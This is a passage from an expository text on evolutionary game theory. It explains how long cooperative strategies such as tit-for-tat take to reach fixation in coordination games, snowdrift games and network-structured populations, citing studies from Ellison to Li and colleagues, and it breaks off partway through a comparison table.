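Of the six payoff rankings for coordination games, only one allows a lone newcomer's chance of taking over to rise as the population grows, and tit-for-tat has that ranking here. In one of the paper's examples, two newcomers who meet earn 13 each and two residents earn 1 each, but when a newcomer meets a resident, the newcomer earns 0.5 and the resident 3. The formula for $\phi_1$ gives a lone newcomer a 14.3% chance of taking over in a population of two and a 15.5% chance in a population of six. In the population of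 two, the resident meets only the newcomer it exploits and earns six times as much, whereas in the population of six, each resident meets the newcomer in only one of its five encounters and earns 2.8 times as much as the newcomer.

The chance falls again beyond six members, and in every coordination game it tends to zero as the population grows. In the ten-round game it falls from the start: 39% with two members, 17% with ten and 4.2% with a hundred.

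### Waiting for a newcomer that succeeds

So far, tit-for-tat has had one chance to take over each population. If offspring occasionally differ from their parents, new tit-for-tat players keep appearing, and the descendants of one of them eventually take over. The time until cooperation takes over is the wait until the first such player appears plus the time its descendants take to spread through the whole population.

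Suppose that each offspring of a defector plays tit-for-tat with a small probability $u$. In a population of defectors, a step then produces a successful newcomer with probability $u\phi_1$, so the mean wait is

$$\frac{1}{u\phi_1}\text{ steps} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{N u \phi_1}\text{ generations}.$$

Nowak and colleagues use $N\phi_1 u$ as the rate at which such populations change from one strategy to the other. The formula requires mutation to be rare enough that each newcomer's line has died out or taken over before the next newcomer appears.

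Each cell of the table gives the mean wait and then the mean duration of the takeover, in generations, for $u$ equal to one in a million. The table includes two earlier cases for comparison.

| Members | Steady 10% advantage | Equal fitness | Tit-for-tat among defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000, then 56 | 1 million, then 99 | 240,000, then 22 |
| 1,000 | 11,000, then 107 | 1 million, then 999 | 1.3 million, then 59 |
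| 10,000 | 1,100, then 156 | 1 million, then 9,999 | $3 \times 10^{17}$, then about 110 |

With a steady advantage, a larger population produces more newcomers per generation, and each has the same chance of success as in a smaller population. The wait for a successful newcomer therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the takeover slowly gets longer. In a population of 100,000, the wait is about 110 generations and the takeover about 200. At equal fitness, each newcomer's chance of success falls as the number of newcomers rises, and the two effects cancel out. The wait stays at $1/u$ generations, and the takeover takes longer than the wait once the population exceeds about $1/u$ members.

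For tit-for-tat, the wait for a successful newcomer is longer than its spread at every population size in the table, and the wait eventually grows exponentially with population size. A population of 10,000 produces a hundred times as many newcomers per generation as one of 100, but each newcomer's chance of taking over falls by a larger factor.

With the same fixed horizon, counts of fixation can therefore fall as populations grow even when cooperators spread quickly. With a horizon of 100,000 generations, tit-for-tat would take over in about 34% of runs with 100 members, 26% of runs with 400 and 7% of runs with 1,000. Hardly any of the remaining runs would contain a growing group of cooperators. Their members would almost all be defectors, with an occasional newcomer whose line would soon die out. When tit-for-tat did take over, the spread would take only a few dozen generations.

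Once tit-for-tat has taken over, constant defectors have almost no chance of replacing it. In a population of 100, a lone defector's chance of doing so is roughly one in $10^{20}$. If mutation worked in both directions at the same rate, even a population of 10,000 would play tit-for-tat nearly all the time, measured over a period much longer than the wait in the table.

Other strategies can end tit-for-tat's dominance much sooner. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* considers players who sometimes defect by mistake, and finds a fixation probability of 1.3% for one tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors, which is still above $1/N$. But a single mistake between two tit-for-tat players can start a long series of retaliations. Unconditional cooperators avoid these, so they can replace tit-for-tat, and defectors can then replace them.

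### Ellison's neighbours

Economists found the same long wait in models of how conventions change, such as which technical standard people use. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, everyone in the population meets everyone else. Players occasionally switch to whatever would earn the most against the current mix of strategies (a *best reply*), and with a small probability $\varepsilon$ a player makes a mistake and does something else. These mistakes have the same role as mutations.

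In the long run, such a population spends nearly all its time with the *risk-dominant* strategy, which is the better choice against someone equally likely to use either strategy. In a coordination game this is the strategy whose threshold is below one half, so here it would be tit-for-tat. But getting there can take a very long time. As Weidenholzer (2010) explains in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, a population that starts with the other strategy switches only when enough players make mistakes together to cross the threshold. If the threshold share is $q^*$, this takes about $(N-1)q^*$ mistakes, and the expected wait grows like $\varepsilon^{-(N-1)q^*}$ as $\varepsilon$ becomes small.

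Reaching tit-for-tat's threshold of 1/17 takes 6 simultaneous mistakes in a population of 100 and 24 in a population of 400. If each player errs independently with probability 1% in each period, at least 6 of 100 players err together about once in 1,900 periods, and at least 24 of 400 about once in 170 billion periods. The outcome in a large population within any realistic time therefore depends on its starting point.

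Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that this depends on who meets whom. He agreed that history largely determines the outcome when large populations match at random, but found that the forces favouring the risk-dominant strategy can prevail much sooner when people interact with a small set of neighbours.

Weidenholzer describes Ellison's model as a ring on which each player interacts only with the $k$ nearest players on either side. A risk-dominant strategy is the best reply whenever at least half of a player's neighbours use it. If $k$ adjacent players switch to it by mistake, the player just beyond each end of this cluster has $k$ of their $2k$ neighbours inside it, so both switch at their next opportunity. The cluster then has $k+2$ members, the next player on each side is in the same position, and the strategy can spread around the whole ring.

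Starting this spread takes at most $k$ mistakes, however many players there are. The expected wait is of order $\varepsilon^{-k}$, whereas under random matching the exponent grows with $N$. A larger ring has more players to convert, but mistakes also start clusters in more places, so each cluster has to cover only its own stretch. *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2015) later based a general definition on this idea, under which a model converges fast if the expected time to reach a set of outcomes stays bounded as $N$ grows, while the expected time to leave it does not.

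The players in these models choose best replies, while members of a Moran process inherit or copy strategies, so the waiting times do not carry over directly. The advantage of a small cluster does carry over, at least in the ten-round game. On a ring where everyone has two neighbours, a lone tit-for-tat player earns 9 on average, less than the 12 that the defectors next to it earn. Two adjacent tit-for-tat players earn 19.5 each, while the defectors beside them still earn 12. Two adjacent tit-for-tat players therefore out-earn their defecting neighbours however large the ring is.

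## Games that keep both strategies

Once tit-for-tat has passed its threshold, selection favors it until it reaches fixation. In a coexistence game, selection favors cooperators while they are rare but begins to favor defectors before defectors die out. Cooperators can therefore remain a large majority for a very long time without reaching fixation.

The standard example is the *snowdrift game*, also known as hawk-dove or chicken. A snowdrift blocks a road between two drivers, and each can shovel or wait in the car. Getting home is worth $b$ to each driver, and clearing the road takes effort $c$, with $b > c > 0$. If both shovel, they split the work.

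| | Partner shovels | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a driver who shovels | $b - c/2$ | $b - c$ |
| Payoff to a driver who waits | $b$ | $0$ |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. Waiting is better if the other driver shovels, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but shovelling is better if the other driver waits, because getting home after doing all the work still beats staying stuck.

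If a share $x$ of a large population shovels, the average payoffs are

$$\pi_C = b - c + \frac{cx}{2}, \qquad \pi_D = bx,$$

and the difference between them is

$$\pi_C - \pi_D = \left(b - \frac{c}{2}\right)(x^* - x), \qquad x^* = \frac{b-c}{b - c/2}.$$

Cooperators do better than defectors when their share is below $x^*$ and worse when it is above, so selection pushes the population back to $x^*$.

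### Eighty per cent cooperators

Let $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, and add 1 to every payoff so that payoffs stay positive and can serve directly as fitness. A cooperator then earns 3.5 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, while a defector earns 4 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The stable mixture is $2/2.5$, or 80% cooperators. In a very large population that starts half and half, the share of cooperators passes 75% after about 11 generations. It then closes about 11% of the remaining gap to 80% each generation and never overshoots.

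In a finite population, the share of cooperators fluctuates around 80%, and they take over only if a fluctuation removes every defector. Selection favors defectors whenever the share is above 80%. In a population of 100, defectors are 8% fitter than cooperators when ten defectors are left, and 14% fitter when only one is left.

The ratio $\gamma_j = T_j^-/T_j^+$ gives the odds that the next change is a loss for cooperators rather than a gain. In a population of 100, these odds rise from just over even at 80 cooperators to 1.14 to 1 at 99, and the product of the odds at each step is 4.3. In a population of 400, the odds cover the same range, but a takeover needs about 80 net gains instead of 20, so the product is about 270. With 1,000 members, it is about a million. The wait for a takeover grows in proportion to this product, apart from a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so it grows exponentially with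 the population.

The size of the fluctuations leads to the same conclusion. The number of defectors at the mixture is proportional to $N$, but its standard deviation is proportional only to $\sqrt{N}$. With 100 members, there are about 20 defectors and the standard deviation is about 12, so losing them all takes a fluctuation of 1.7 standard deviations. The required fluctuation rises to 3.4 standard deviations with 400 members and 5.4 with 1,000.

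Antal and Scheuring derived the leading growth of the fixation time for any coexistence game. For these payoffs it is

$$\sqrt{N}\,e^{0.0138N}.$$

The formula leaves out a constant factor, so only its growth with population size can be compared with that of the exact sum used for cooperators with a steady advantage. The table shows both for a single newcomer that takes over.

| Members | $\sqrt{N}\,e^{0.0138N}$ | Exact steps | Exact generations | Steps at equal fitness |
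|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 8,000 | 80 | 9,900 |
| 400 | 5,000 | 940,000 | 2,350 | 159,600 |
| 1,000 | 30 million | 5 billion | 5 million | 999,000 |

When the population grows from 100 to 400 members, the formula predicts about a 125-fold increase in the takeover time, and the exact increase is 118-fold. From 400 to 1,000, the factors are about 6,200 and 5,400. The leading formula is already a good guide to growth at these sizes. With human generations of twenty years, the takeover in a population of 1,000 would last about a hundred million years.

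A common shortcut is to assume that fluctuations around the mixture follow a bell curve. Here it gives an exponent of 0.0147 instead of 0.0138, which overestimates the fixation time about 2.5-fold in a population of 1,000 and about 10,000-fold in a population of 10,000. Mobilia and Assaf (2009), in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection*, found the same kind of error in coordination games. They avoided it with a method that follows the most probable path to fixation, and its predictions for coexistence games agreed closely with numerical solutions.

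### When selection is weak

All these times assume that payoffs count fully. As with the one-third law, Traulsen and colleagues found two limits. If $w$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, chance fluctuations fade and the two strategies coexist stably. If $Nw$ is much smaller than 1, drift dominates.

Mobilia and Assaf's results cover the range between these limits, where $w$ is small but $Nw$ is large. In this game, the wait for cooperators to take over grows as $\sqrt{N}\,e^{0.05Nw}$ and the wait for defectors as $\sqrt{N}\,e^{0.8Nw}$. Each exponent is proportional to the square of the distance from the mixture to fixation, which is 20 percentage points for cooperators and 80 for defectors. With $w = 0.01$ and 1,000 members, the cooperators' exponent is only 0.5, so selection does little to keep the last defectors from dying out.

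### A small population that looks like a victory

In a snowdrift game with 100 members, a lone cooperator among defectors has a 65% chance of taking over, which takes 80 generations on average. A lone cooperator with a steady 10% advantage takes over only 9% of the time. Someone who simulated only populations of 100 could easily conclude that cooperation beats defection outright in the snowdrift game, and by a wider margin than in the game where cooperators have a steady advantage.

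As the population grows, the chance that a lone cooperator's line takes over approaches Antal and Scheuring's limit of $1 - 1/r_0$, as it does for a strategy with a steady advantage. Rare cooperators are three times as fit as defectors here, so the limit is two thirds. If the line survives its early generations, it reaches the mixture, and from there cooperators are almost certain to take over eventually. Even with 100 members, the chance that defectors win from the mixture is only about one in ten trillion. A lone cooperator's line is therefore about as likely to take over a population of 1,000 as one of 100, but it takes millions of generations in the larger population and 80 in the smaller.

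Suppose now that half the population cooperates at the start and each run stops after 10,000 steps. The fractions and shares in the table are rough estimates.

| Members | Mean fixation time in steps | Cooperators fixed by step 10,000 | Mean share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,400 | 75% | 95% |
| 225 | 70,000 | 8% | 81% |
| 400 | 940,000 | 0.2% | 79% |

As the population grows, the share of runs that end in fixation falls from three quarters to almost none, and defectors win almost no runs at any size. Cooperators with a steady 10% advantage showed the same pattern, but longer runs would distinguish the two cases. In a population of 400, about nine in ten takeovers by cooperators with the steady advantage happen within 26,400 steps, but only about 2% would in a game that keeps both strategies.

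Altrock and Traulsen's approximation for weak selection implies that the snowdrift game slows takeover, by about 7% with 100 members and $w = 0.01$. In the small population at full selection strength, however, the same payoffs make takeover about a fifth faster than drift alone, because cooperators climb quickly to 80% and the remaining obstacle is small. A fixation time below the neutral value therefore does not prove that selection favours the winner throughout the takeover.

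### Close to the boundary between games

Antal and Scheuring explored how a game in which two strategies coexist becomes one that a single strategy wins. In their examples, the first strategy earns $a$ against itself and 4 against the second, while the second earns 3 against the first and 1 against itself. Selection keeps both strategies if $a$ is below 3, but the first strategy always earns more if $a$ is above 3.

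When $a = 1$, the exponential growth of the fixation time is obvious even in small populations. As $a$ approaches 3, this growth appears only in increasingly large populations, and in smaller ones the fixation time can even be below the neutral value. Their formula shows how quickly the required size grows. The last column of the table omits the factor of $\sqrt{N}$.

| Payoff $a$ | Share of the first strategy in the stable mixture | Extra members that multiply the time by ten |
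|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 11 |
| 2 | 75% | 46 |
| 2.5 | 86% | 176 |
| 2.9 | 97% | 4,200 |

With $a = 2.9$ and 100 members, the mixture contains only about three players of the second strategy. Chance soon removes them, and the run looks like an ordinary win for the first strategy. When $a$ is exactly 3, the fixation time grows as $N^{3/2}$ steps, more slowly than under drift but faster than the $N \ln N$ of a strategy with a steady advantage.

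An experimenter with only a few hundred members may therefore be unable to tell from fixation times which side of the boundary a game is on. Measuring payoffs directly is easier. If each strategy earns more than the other when only a few players use it, the game keeps both strategies in a large enough population.

### How a lasting mixture ends

A state that lasts very long but not forever is *metastable*. *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (2017) uses the term for a mixture around which the numbers of each type fluctuate for many generations, although extinction is eventually certain. In that model, the population can grow, shrink and die out. In a Moran process, the population size stays constant, but the coexistence of the two strategies eventually ends.

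Assaf and Mobilia (2010) describe two stages in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*. First, unless one strategy starts so rare that it dies out at once, the population settles around the mixture and its starting numbers stop mattering. After that, the chance that both strategies are still present at time $t$ falls as $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the mean absorption time, so the risk of losing one strategy stays the same however long both have lasted.

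A process of this kind is memoryless, so a population that has stayed mixed for a million generations is no closer to takeover than one that has just become mixed. The waits also vary widely. About one run in ten ends within a tenth of the mean time, and another one in ten lasts more than 2.3 times the mean.

Chalub and Souza define metastability through the final winner instead of the waiting time. They picture the payoffs as a landscape, $V(x)$, whose slope at each share is the defectors' payoff minus the cooperators'. In the example,

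$$V(x) = 1.25x^2 - 2x.$$

The stable mixture is at $x = 0.8$, where $V$ has its minimum of $-0.8$. At full cooperation $V$ is 0.05 higher, and at full defection it is 0.8 higher. These differences are the same two numbers as in Mobilia and Assaf's exponents.

Chalub and Souza call a mixture *essentially metastable* if each strategy keeps a real chance of taking over from that mixture, however large the population. This requires both climbs to be equally high, since a growing population magnifies any difference between them. In a two-player game, only an exactly even mixture qualifies. An 80% mixture can qualify only in a game with more players, and five are enough.

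By this definition the 80% mixture is not essential, and a large population of this kind counts as dominated by cooperators. Cooperators do eventually win, but that label would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what such a population looks like. Chalub and Souza also suggest that only essential mixtures may last exponentially long. The exact sum is evidence against this for fixed payoffs, since the 80% mixture lasts about five billion steps with 1,000 members and ten times longer for roughly every 167 members added.

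They also warn that the exact formula for a strategy's chance of winning can give wrong answers on a computer. In a symmetric four-player game, each strategy must have a one in two chance of winning from an even start. But when they programmed the formula in the obvious way, the computed chance fell towards zero as the population grew, because rounding errors made two equally high climbs come out unequal.

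### Mixed behaviour inside one strategy

So far each player has either always cooperated or always defected. A population could also reach 80% cooperation if every player cooperated 80% of the time. All players would then use the same strategy, so the population would have reached fixation even though a fifth of all actions would be defections.

In *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026) asked which of these two arrangements a finite population ends up with. They used the hawk-dove game, in which animals either fight over a resource worth $V$ or give way, and two animals that fight lose $C$ between them. If $C$ is larger than $V$, the stable share of hawkish actions is $V/C$. Each animal in their model has a fixed probability of playing hawk.

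Researchers had argued that chance in finite populations should favour the single shared strategy, but in simulations from the 1990s it did not always win. Nunn and colleagues explained why. They set $C = 2V$, so that the stable share is one half, and mixed pure hawks, pure doves and animals that play each action half the time. When each type starts as a third of the population, their formula gives the half-and-half animals about a 51% chance of taking over. This is well above their starting share, but it does not approach certainty as the population grows. When they don't take over, they die out and leave a mixture of pure hawks and pure doves. Simulations with 2,000 animals matched the formula.

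Nunn and colleagues report that if one of the two remaining strategies plays hawk more often than $V/C$ and the other less often, the time until one takes over grows exponentially with population size. In this case, each strategy does better when the other is common, as in the snowdrift game. If both play hawk more often than $V/C$, or both less often, the researchers report that the time is proportional to population size. Time is measured so that each animal has about the same number of encounters per unit of time, whatever the population size.

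The proportional growth makes sense when a third strategy, on the other side of $V/C$, keeps the average behaviour at $V/C$. All strategies then earn nearly the same, so the two on the same side compete mainly by drift, which takes a number of generations proportional to $N$. With only two strategies, both at fixed distances below $V/C$, the one closer to $V/C$ always earns more. Antal and Scheuring's result for a steady winner should then apply, and the time in generations should grow only as $\ln N$.

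These results mean that whether a simulation of cooperation ever fixes can depend on which strategies it allows. Pure cooperators and pure defectors may coexist almost forever at 80% cooperation. If the simulation also allows players who cooperate 80% of the time, the same population may fix much sooner, with hardly any change in the overall rate of cooperation.

### Ten thousand members for five generations

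Knight and colleagues saw no fixation in their queueing runs with 10,000 members, and took this to show that a large Moran process behaves like the equations for infinite populations. Those runs lasted only five generations, too few for any takeover, so the evidence is instead the shift from an even split to a share near 56%.

Drift cannot account for that move. Over five generations, drift would give the share in a single run a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, but all ten runs ended almost four standard deviations from where they began, in the same direction.

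These runs all started below the predicted share, which makes it harder to tell a stable mixture from a slow takeover. A strategy whose advantage became very small near 56% could also rise and then seem to stop. Runs that started at 70% and fell back would rule this out. Knight and colleagues have stronger evidence from their estimates of both strategies' fitness at 120 different shares. The two fitness curves cross at the predicted mixture, and each strategy is fitter than the other when it is rare.

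The runs with small populations cannot show whether the game keeps both strategies. A single user of the first strategy took over in 52% of 2,000 trials with four members and in 30% of trials with 24, compared with 25% and 4% under drift. This fits a coexistence game, in which a rare strategy does well, but a strategy that was about 44% fitter than its rival, however many members used it, would also take over in about 30% of trials with 24 members.

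Together, the fitness curves and the large runs are good evidence that selection pushes this population towards a mixture, but they don't show how long the mixture would last. That depends on how strongly selection opposes each strategy as it nears takeover, and five generations near 56% provide almost no information about the odds at 90% or 99%.

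## Networks: who can replace whom

In a well-mixed population, a newcomer's offspring can take anyone's place. Many strategies spread more locally, as when a student copies a friend or a seed lands near its parent plant. Researchers model local spread with a *network*, also called a graph, in which each member occupies one node and can replace only members at linked nodes. In an *undirected* network, every link works both ways. In a *directed* network, some links work only one way, like the link from an influencer to a follower.

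On a network, the order of birth and death can determine whether takeover is quick or impossible, even with the same network and payoffs. Under the *birth-death* rule, a member reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under the *death-birth* rule, a random member dies first, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place.

### The same odds and a longer wait

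On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, a lone newcomer's descendants always form one unbroken stretch. Their number changes only when someone's offspring replaces a neighbour across one end of that stretch. Under the birth-death rule, if newcomers are $r$ times as fit as residents and $W$ is the total fitness of the population, the number rises with probability $r/W$ and falls with probability $1/W$. These two probabilities have the same ratio as in a well-mixed population, so the fixation probability is also the same, about 9% for $r = 1.1$.

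Fixation takes much longer on the ring, though. When 200 of the 400 members are newcomers, their number changes in about one step in 200 on the ring, compared with one in two in a well-mixed population. The table gives mean fixation times, in steps, for a lone newcomer.

| Members | Who can replace whom | Equal fitness | 10% fitter | Unlimited advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Anyone | 9,900 | 5,600 | 510 |
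| 100 | Neighbours on a ring | 167,000 | 83,000 | 4,950 |
| 400 | Anyone | 160,000 | 34,800 | 2,620 |
| 400 | Neighbours on a ring | 10.7 million | 1.6 million | 79,800 |

On a ring, fixation time grows roughly as $N^3$ steps at equal fitness and as $N^2$ with a steady advantage, compared with $N^2$ and $N \ln N$ in a well-mixed population. A 10% fitter newcomer needs about 4,000 generations to take over a ring of 400, compared with 87 in a well-mixed population. *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak, 2017) gives the neutral time on a ring as $N(N^2-1)/6$. The 10% figures for the ring come from the same exact sum as those for the well-mixed population, and the last column uses limits from Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues.

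A star network also changes the odds. One central node, the hub, is linked to every outer node, and the outer nodes have no other links. A newcomer on an outer node can reach another outer node only through the hub, so its line has to reproduce twice to take over one more outer node, and its advantage counts twice. On a large star the fixation probability is therefore close to $1 - 1/r^2$, or 17% for $r = 1.1$, nearly double the usual 9%.

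The same detour makes takeover slow. Suppose the newcomers are so fit that residents never reproduce. With 200 newcomers among 400, the hub is the parent in only one step out of 200, and half of its offspring land on nodes that newcomers already hold. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues' formula gives a takeover time of about 889,000 steps, more than eleven times as long as on the ring and about 340 times as long as in the well-mixed population. Brewster and colleagues note that networks that raise a fitter newcomer's chance of takeover typically also make takeover slower.

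### How slow a network can be

Computer scientists call a process fast if its duration grows no faster than some fixed power of $N$. In 2014, Josep Díaz and his co-workers proved that takeover by a newcomer with a constant advantage is fast in this sense on every undirected network. They later showed that it can take exponentially long on directed networks.

Brewster and colleagues illustrate the slow case with a network of four columns. Newcomers start in the two left columns and residents in the two right ones. Links run both ways, except for one-way links from each outer column into the column beside it. Newcomers have to climb the third column one node at a time. Residents in the fourth column keep placing offspring in the nodes the newcomers have just taken, and no newcomer can place offspring directly in the fourth column. Residents climbing the second column face the same problem from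 newcomers in the first. In simulations, the newcomers' fixation time grew exponentially with $N$ when they had a 10% advantage, but only as a power of $N$ when they had a hundredfold advantage.

A large enough fitness advantage makes takeover fast on any network in which every node can reach every other. Brewster and colleagues proved that fixation takes at most $3N^3$ steps if newcomers are at least $N^2$ times as fit as residents. For 100 members that means 10,000 times as fit, which they admit is unrealistic. A much smaller advantage is enough when every node has as many incoming links as outgoing ones. The fitness of newcomers relative to residents then only has to exceed the ratio between the largest and smallest number of links per node. On a square lattice with a few long-range links added, where every node has four or five links, any advantage above 25% is enough.

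Their most practical result requires no simulation of the process. Let $f$ be the fixation probability of a newcomer with no advantage that starts at the worst possible node. Solving $N$ linear equations gives $f$, and the fixation time for any $r \geq 1$ is then at most

$$\frac{N^6}{f^4}.$$

Two types with constant fitness can therefore coexist for an exponentially long time only if $f$ is exponentially small, meaning that the network has at least one node from which a neutral newcomer has almost no chance of taking over.

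Brewster and colleagues proved that $f$ is at least $1/N^2$ for a broad class of networks, which includes all undirected ones. The bound on takeover time is then $N^{14}$. This limits how fast takeover time can grow with $N$, but for 400 members it is a 37-digit number, too large to help in choosing a time horizon. Actual times are usually far shorter. The undirected star was the slowest of all 5,048 five-node networks in which every node can reach every other. Some directed networks are exponentially slow, but most small ones reach fixation reasonably quickly.

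These guarantees also depend on constant fitness. The snowdrift game takes exponentially long to reach fixation in a well-mixed population, which is an undirected network that links everyone to everyone else.

### A fitter newcomer can take longer

On a star of four nodes, a newcomer that starts on an outer node takes longest to fix when it is about 2.3% fitter than the residents. Brewster and colleagues attribute this to stochastic slowdown, which also occurs in well-mixed populations. They tested every starting node on all 83 networks of four nodes, and in 182 of the 332 cases the fixation time rose at first as the newcomer's fitness increased.

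Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues found that on undirected networks other than rings and complete networks, fixation time can peak away from equal fitness ($r = 1$). On a line of three nodes the peak is at $r = 1.4253$, so a newcomer with a 40% advantage takes longer to take over than a neutral one. Among networks of six nodes, the peak ranges from $r = 0.9991$ to $r = 1.2559$. Above some value of $r$, fixation time always keeps falling as $r$ increases, but their method does not predict that value.

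One example is the octahedron, a network of six nodes in which each node is linked to all the others except the opposite one. A newcomer's fixation probability is the same as in a well-mixed population of six, but the time to takeover depends on which arrangements of newcomers a run passes through, as well as on their number. Three newcomers that are all neighbours of each other have six links to residents, while three in a line have eight, so the triangle changes less often.

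### Games on a ring

In a game on a network, payoffs depend on neighbours, which can remove the exponential wait. Altrock and colleagues studied rings under extremely strong selection, where the competitor with the higher payoff always wins. In a well-mixed population, the fixation time of a coexistence game tends to infinity as selection becomes this strong, but on a ring some coexistence games reach fixation in a number of steps proportional to $N$, $N^2$ or $N^3$.

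Their formulas cover the snowdrift game from the previous section, in which two cooperators earn 3.5 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and in a mixed pair the cooperator earns 3 and the defector 4. In a well-mixed population, cooperators earn more than defectors only while they make up less than 80% of the population. On a ring, as in Ellison's model, the payoffs at the border between the two groups stay the same however large the groups are. A cooperator at the border has one neighbour of each kind and earns 6.5, while the defector next to it earns 5.

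Under the death-birth rule, a lone cooperator becomes two with probability two thirds and otherwise dies out. Once there are two, the number of cooperators never falls until only one defector remains. That defector earns 8 from its two cooperating neighbours, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 7, so the defector replaces either neighbour that dies. When one of the two defectors then dies, a cooperator replaces it, leaving a single defector again. On average, the population is down to a single defector three times before defectors die out, and the whole takeover takes $N(3N+5)/6$ steps.

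| Members | Well-mixed | Ring, death-birth rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 steps | 5,100 steps |
| 400 | 940,000 steps | 80,300 steps |
| 1,000 | 5 billion steps | 501,000 steps |

The two columns assume different selection strengths, since fitness equals payoff in the first and selection is unlimited in the second. Stronger selection would make the well-mixed times longer, so the comparison understates the difference.

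Under the birth-death rule, the same game on the same ring never reaches fixation. The highest earner in the whole population always reproduces, so one cooperator becomes two and then three. The middle cooperator then earns 7, more than anyone else, so only it reproduces from then on, and its offspring replace only the cooperators on either side of it. The population stays at three cooperators and $N-3$ defectors forever, even though cooperators earn more than defectors at both borders.

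Fixation can also fail in the prisoner's dilemma when almost everyone cooperates. Suppose one defector appears in a ring of cooperators under the death-birth rule, with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$. If it spreads to a neighbour, the two defectors earn 3 each, the cooperators next to them earn 1, and the rest earn 4. When a cooperator next to the pair dies, the cooperator on its far side replaces it, because 4 beats 3. When one of the defectors dies, the other replaces it, because 3 beats 1. A ring of 400 would then permanently have 398 cooperators and two defectors. Selection in real models is finite, so such a pair would eventually grow or disappear, but it could last a long time.

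A defector can break out of this pair only if the benefit is less than twice the cost. Altrock and colleagues simulated such a case, with a benefit of 8 and a cost of 5, on a ring of ten. Defectors that took over needed 48 steps on average under the death-birth rule and 17 under the birth-death rule. Under the birth-death rule, the defectors at the borders earn more than anyone else, so one of them reproduces in every step, and half of the offspring land outside the group. Under the death-birth rule, defectors advance only when a death occurs at a border.

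The two rules differed even more in the snowdrift example. Two defectors earned 1 each and two cooperators 4 each, while in a mixed pair the defector earned 8 and the cooperator 3. Defectors again took 17 steps to take over under the birth-death rule, but 218 under the death-birth rule, with a standard deviation of 169. A defector inside the group of defectors earns only 2, so when a defector at the border dies, a cooperator replaces it. The border then retreats as often as it advances, and the fixation time grows as $N^3$. At this population size, fixation took about a third longer than under drift.

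These exact times do not carry over to lattices and irregular networks, where borders have many shapes.

### Networks that keep changing

Links between people often change before a strategy can take over. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, found that the speed of spread can then affect which strategy eventually takes over.

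They began with fixed networks of 200 nodes with an average of six links each. A random fraction $p$ of the links is active at any time, and a new random selection replaces it after every $g$ updates. In each round, every node plays the prisoner's dilemma with its active neighbours. One random node then either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Fitness is 1 plus 0.01 times the payoff, so selection is weak.

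Every run starts with one cooperator and continues, with no time limit, until one strategy has taken over. Li and colleagues estimated each fixation probability from 400,000 runs. They needed that many because the neutral probability is only 0.5% and weak selection changes it little.

The study compared *random regular* networks, in which every node has the same number of links, with *scale-free* networks, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many. For each kind, it measured the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio at which a lone cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/200.

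When all links are permanently active, cooperators need a higher ratio on scale-free networks than on random regular ones. The same is true when 70% of the links are active, but when 30% are active, cooperators need a lower ratio on scale-free networks. As $g$ grows, this advantage of scale-free networks shrinks, and they lose it at a smaller fraction of active links.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by a trade-off between the odds of takeover and its speed. Hubs have many neighbours who can copy them, so strategies spread faster on scale-free networks. To measure this speed, they calculate how far back the strategies of two members go before they trace to the same source, ignoring payoffs. For a network that stays in place for $g$ updates, the chance that a lone cooperator takes over within that time is approximately

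$$\rho\,(1 - e^{-g/t}),$$

where $\rho$ is the fixation probability on that network and $t$ the fixation time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperators take over a random regular network with probability $\rho = 0.55\%$, in an average of $t = 40{,}000$ updates when they succeed, while a scale-free network has $\rho = 0.52\%$ and $t = 15{,}000$. If the links change after 10,000 updates, the probability that cooperators take over before then is 0.12% on the regular network and 0.25% on the scale-free one. If the links last for 200,000 updates, cooperators are more likely to take over on the regular network, with probability 0.55% compared with 0.52%.

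A run that has not finished when the links change continues on the next network, so this formula covers only part of the process. The rest depends on how far cooperators have formed clusters, in which they help each other, before the links change. These clusters form sooner on a network where strategies spread quickly. When many links are active, the fixation probabilities on the two kinds of network differ more and the times differ less, so faster spread no longer makes up for the lower probability of fixation.

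Li and colleagues analysed this mechanism with $g = 10{,}000$. They sometimes call $g$ a number of generations, but each update changes at most one member, so 10,000 updates amount to 50 generations in a population of 200. A neutral newcomer needs 199 generations on average to take over a well-mixed population of that size, so the networks in this analysis probably change long before most takeovers could finish.

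The reversal also appeared when Li and colleagues rewired links instead of switching them on and off, and in networks built from records of real contacts. One record covered 113 people at a conference over two and a half days. Cooperators did better on the real networks than on evened-out versions with the same number of links when each network contained half an hour of contacts, but worse when each contained six hours. Data from a hospital, a school and an office gave the same pattern.

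The theory assumes that cooperators are scattered at random whenever the links change, which would destroy every cluster. Simulations by Li and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption. Cooperators had a lower fixation probability when the simulations alternated between scale-free and random regular networks than when they used either kind alone. Li and colleagues think this is because successive selections from the same network are similar enough to preserve some clusters. If so, the theory leaves out part of what helps cooperators, although its predictions agreed well with the simulations.

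### Seventeen fixations in 6,300 runs

In Johnson and Smirnov's 2020 draft, one strategy or the other took over completely in only 17 of the 6,300 runs on scale-free networks (0.27%). Yet the median final share of cooperators was 0.889, and 78.2% of the runs ended with more than three quarters cooperating. The published 2021 article omits these runs.

This may seem to contradict the finding that strategies spread quickly on scale-free networks, but the two studies measured different things under different conditions.

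| | Li and colleagues | Johnson and Smirnov's draft |
|---|---|---|
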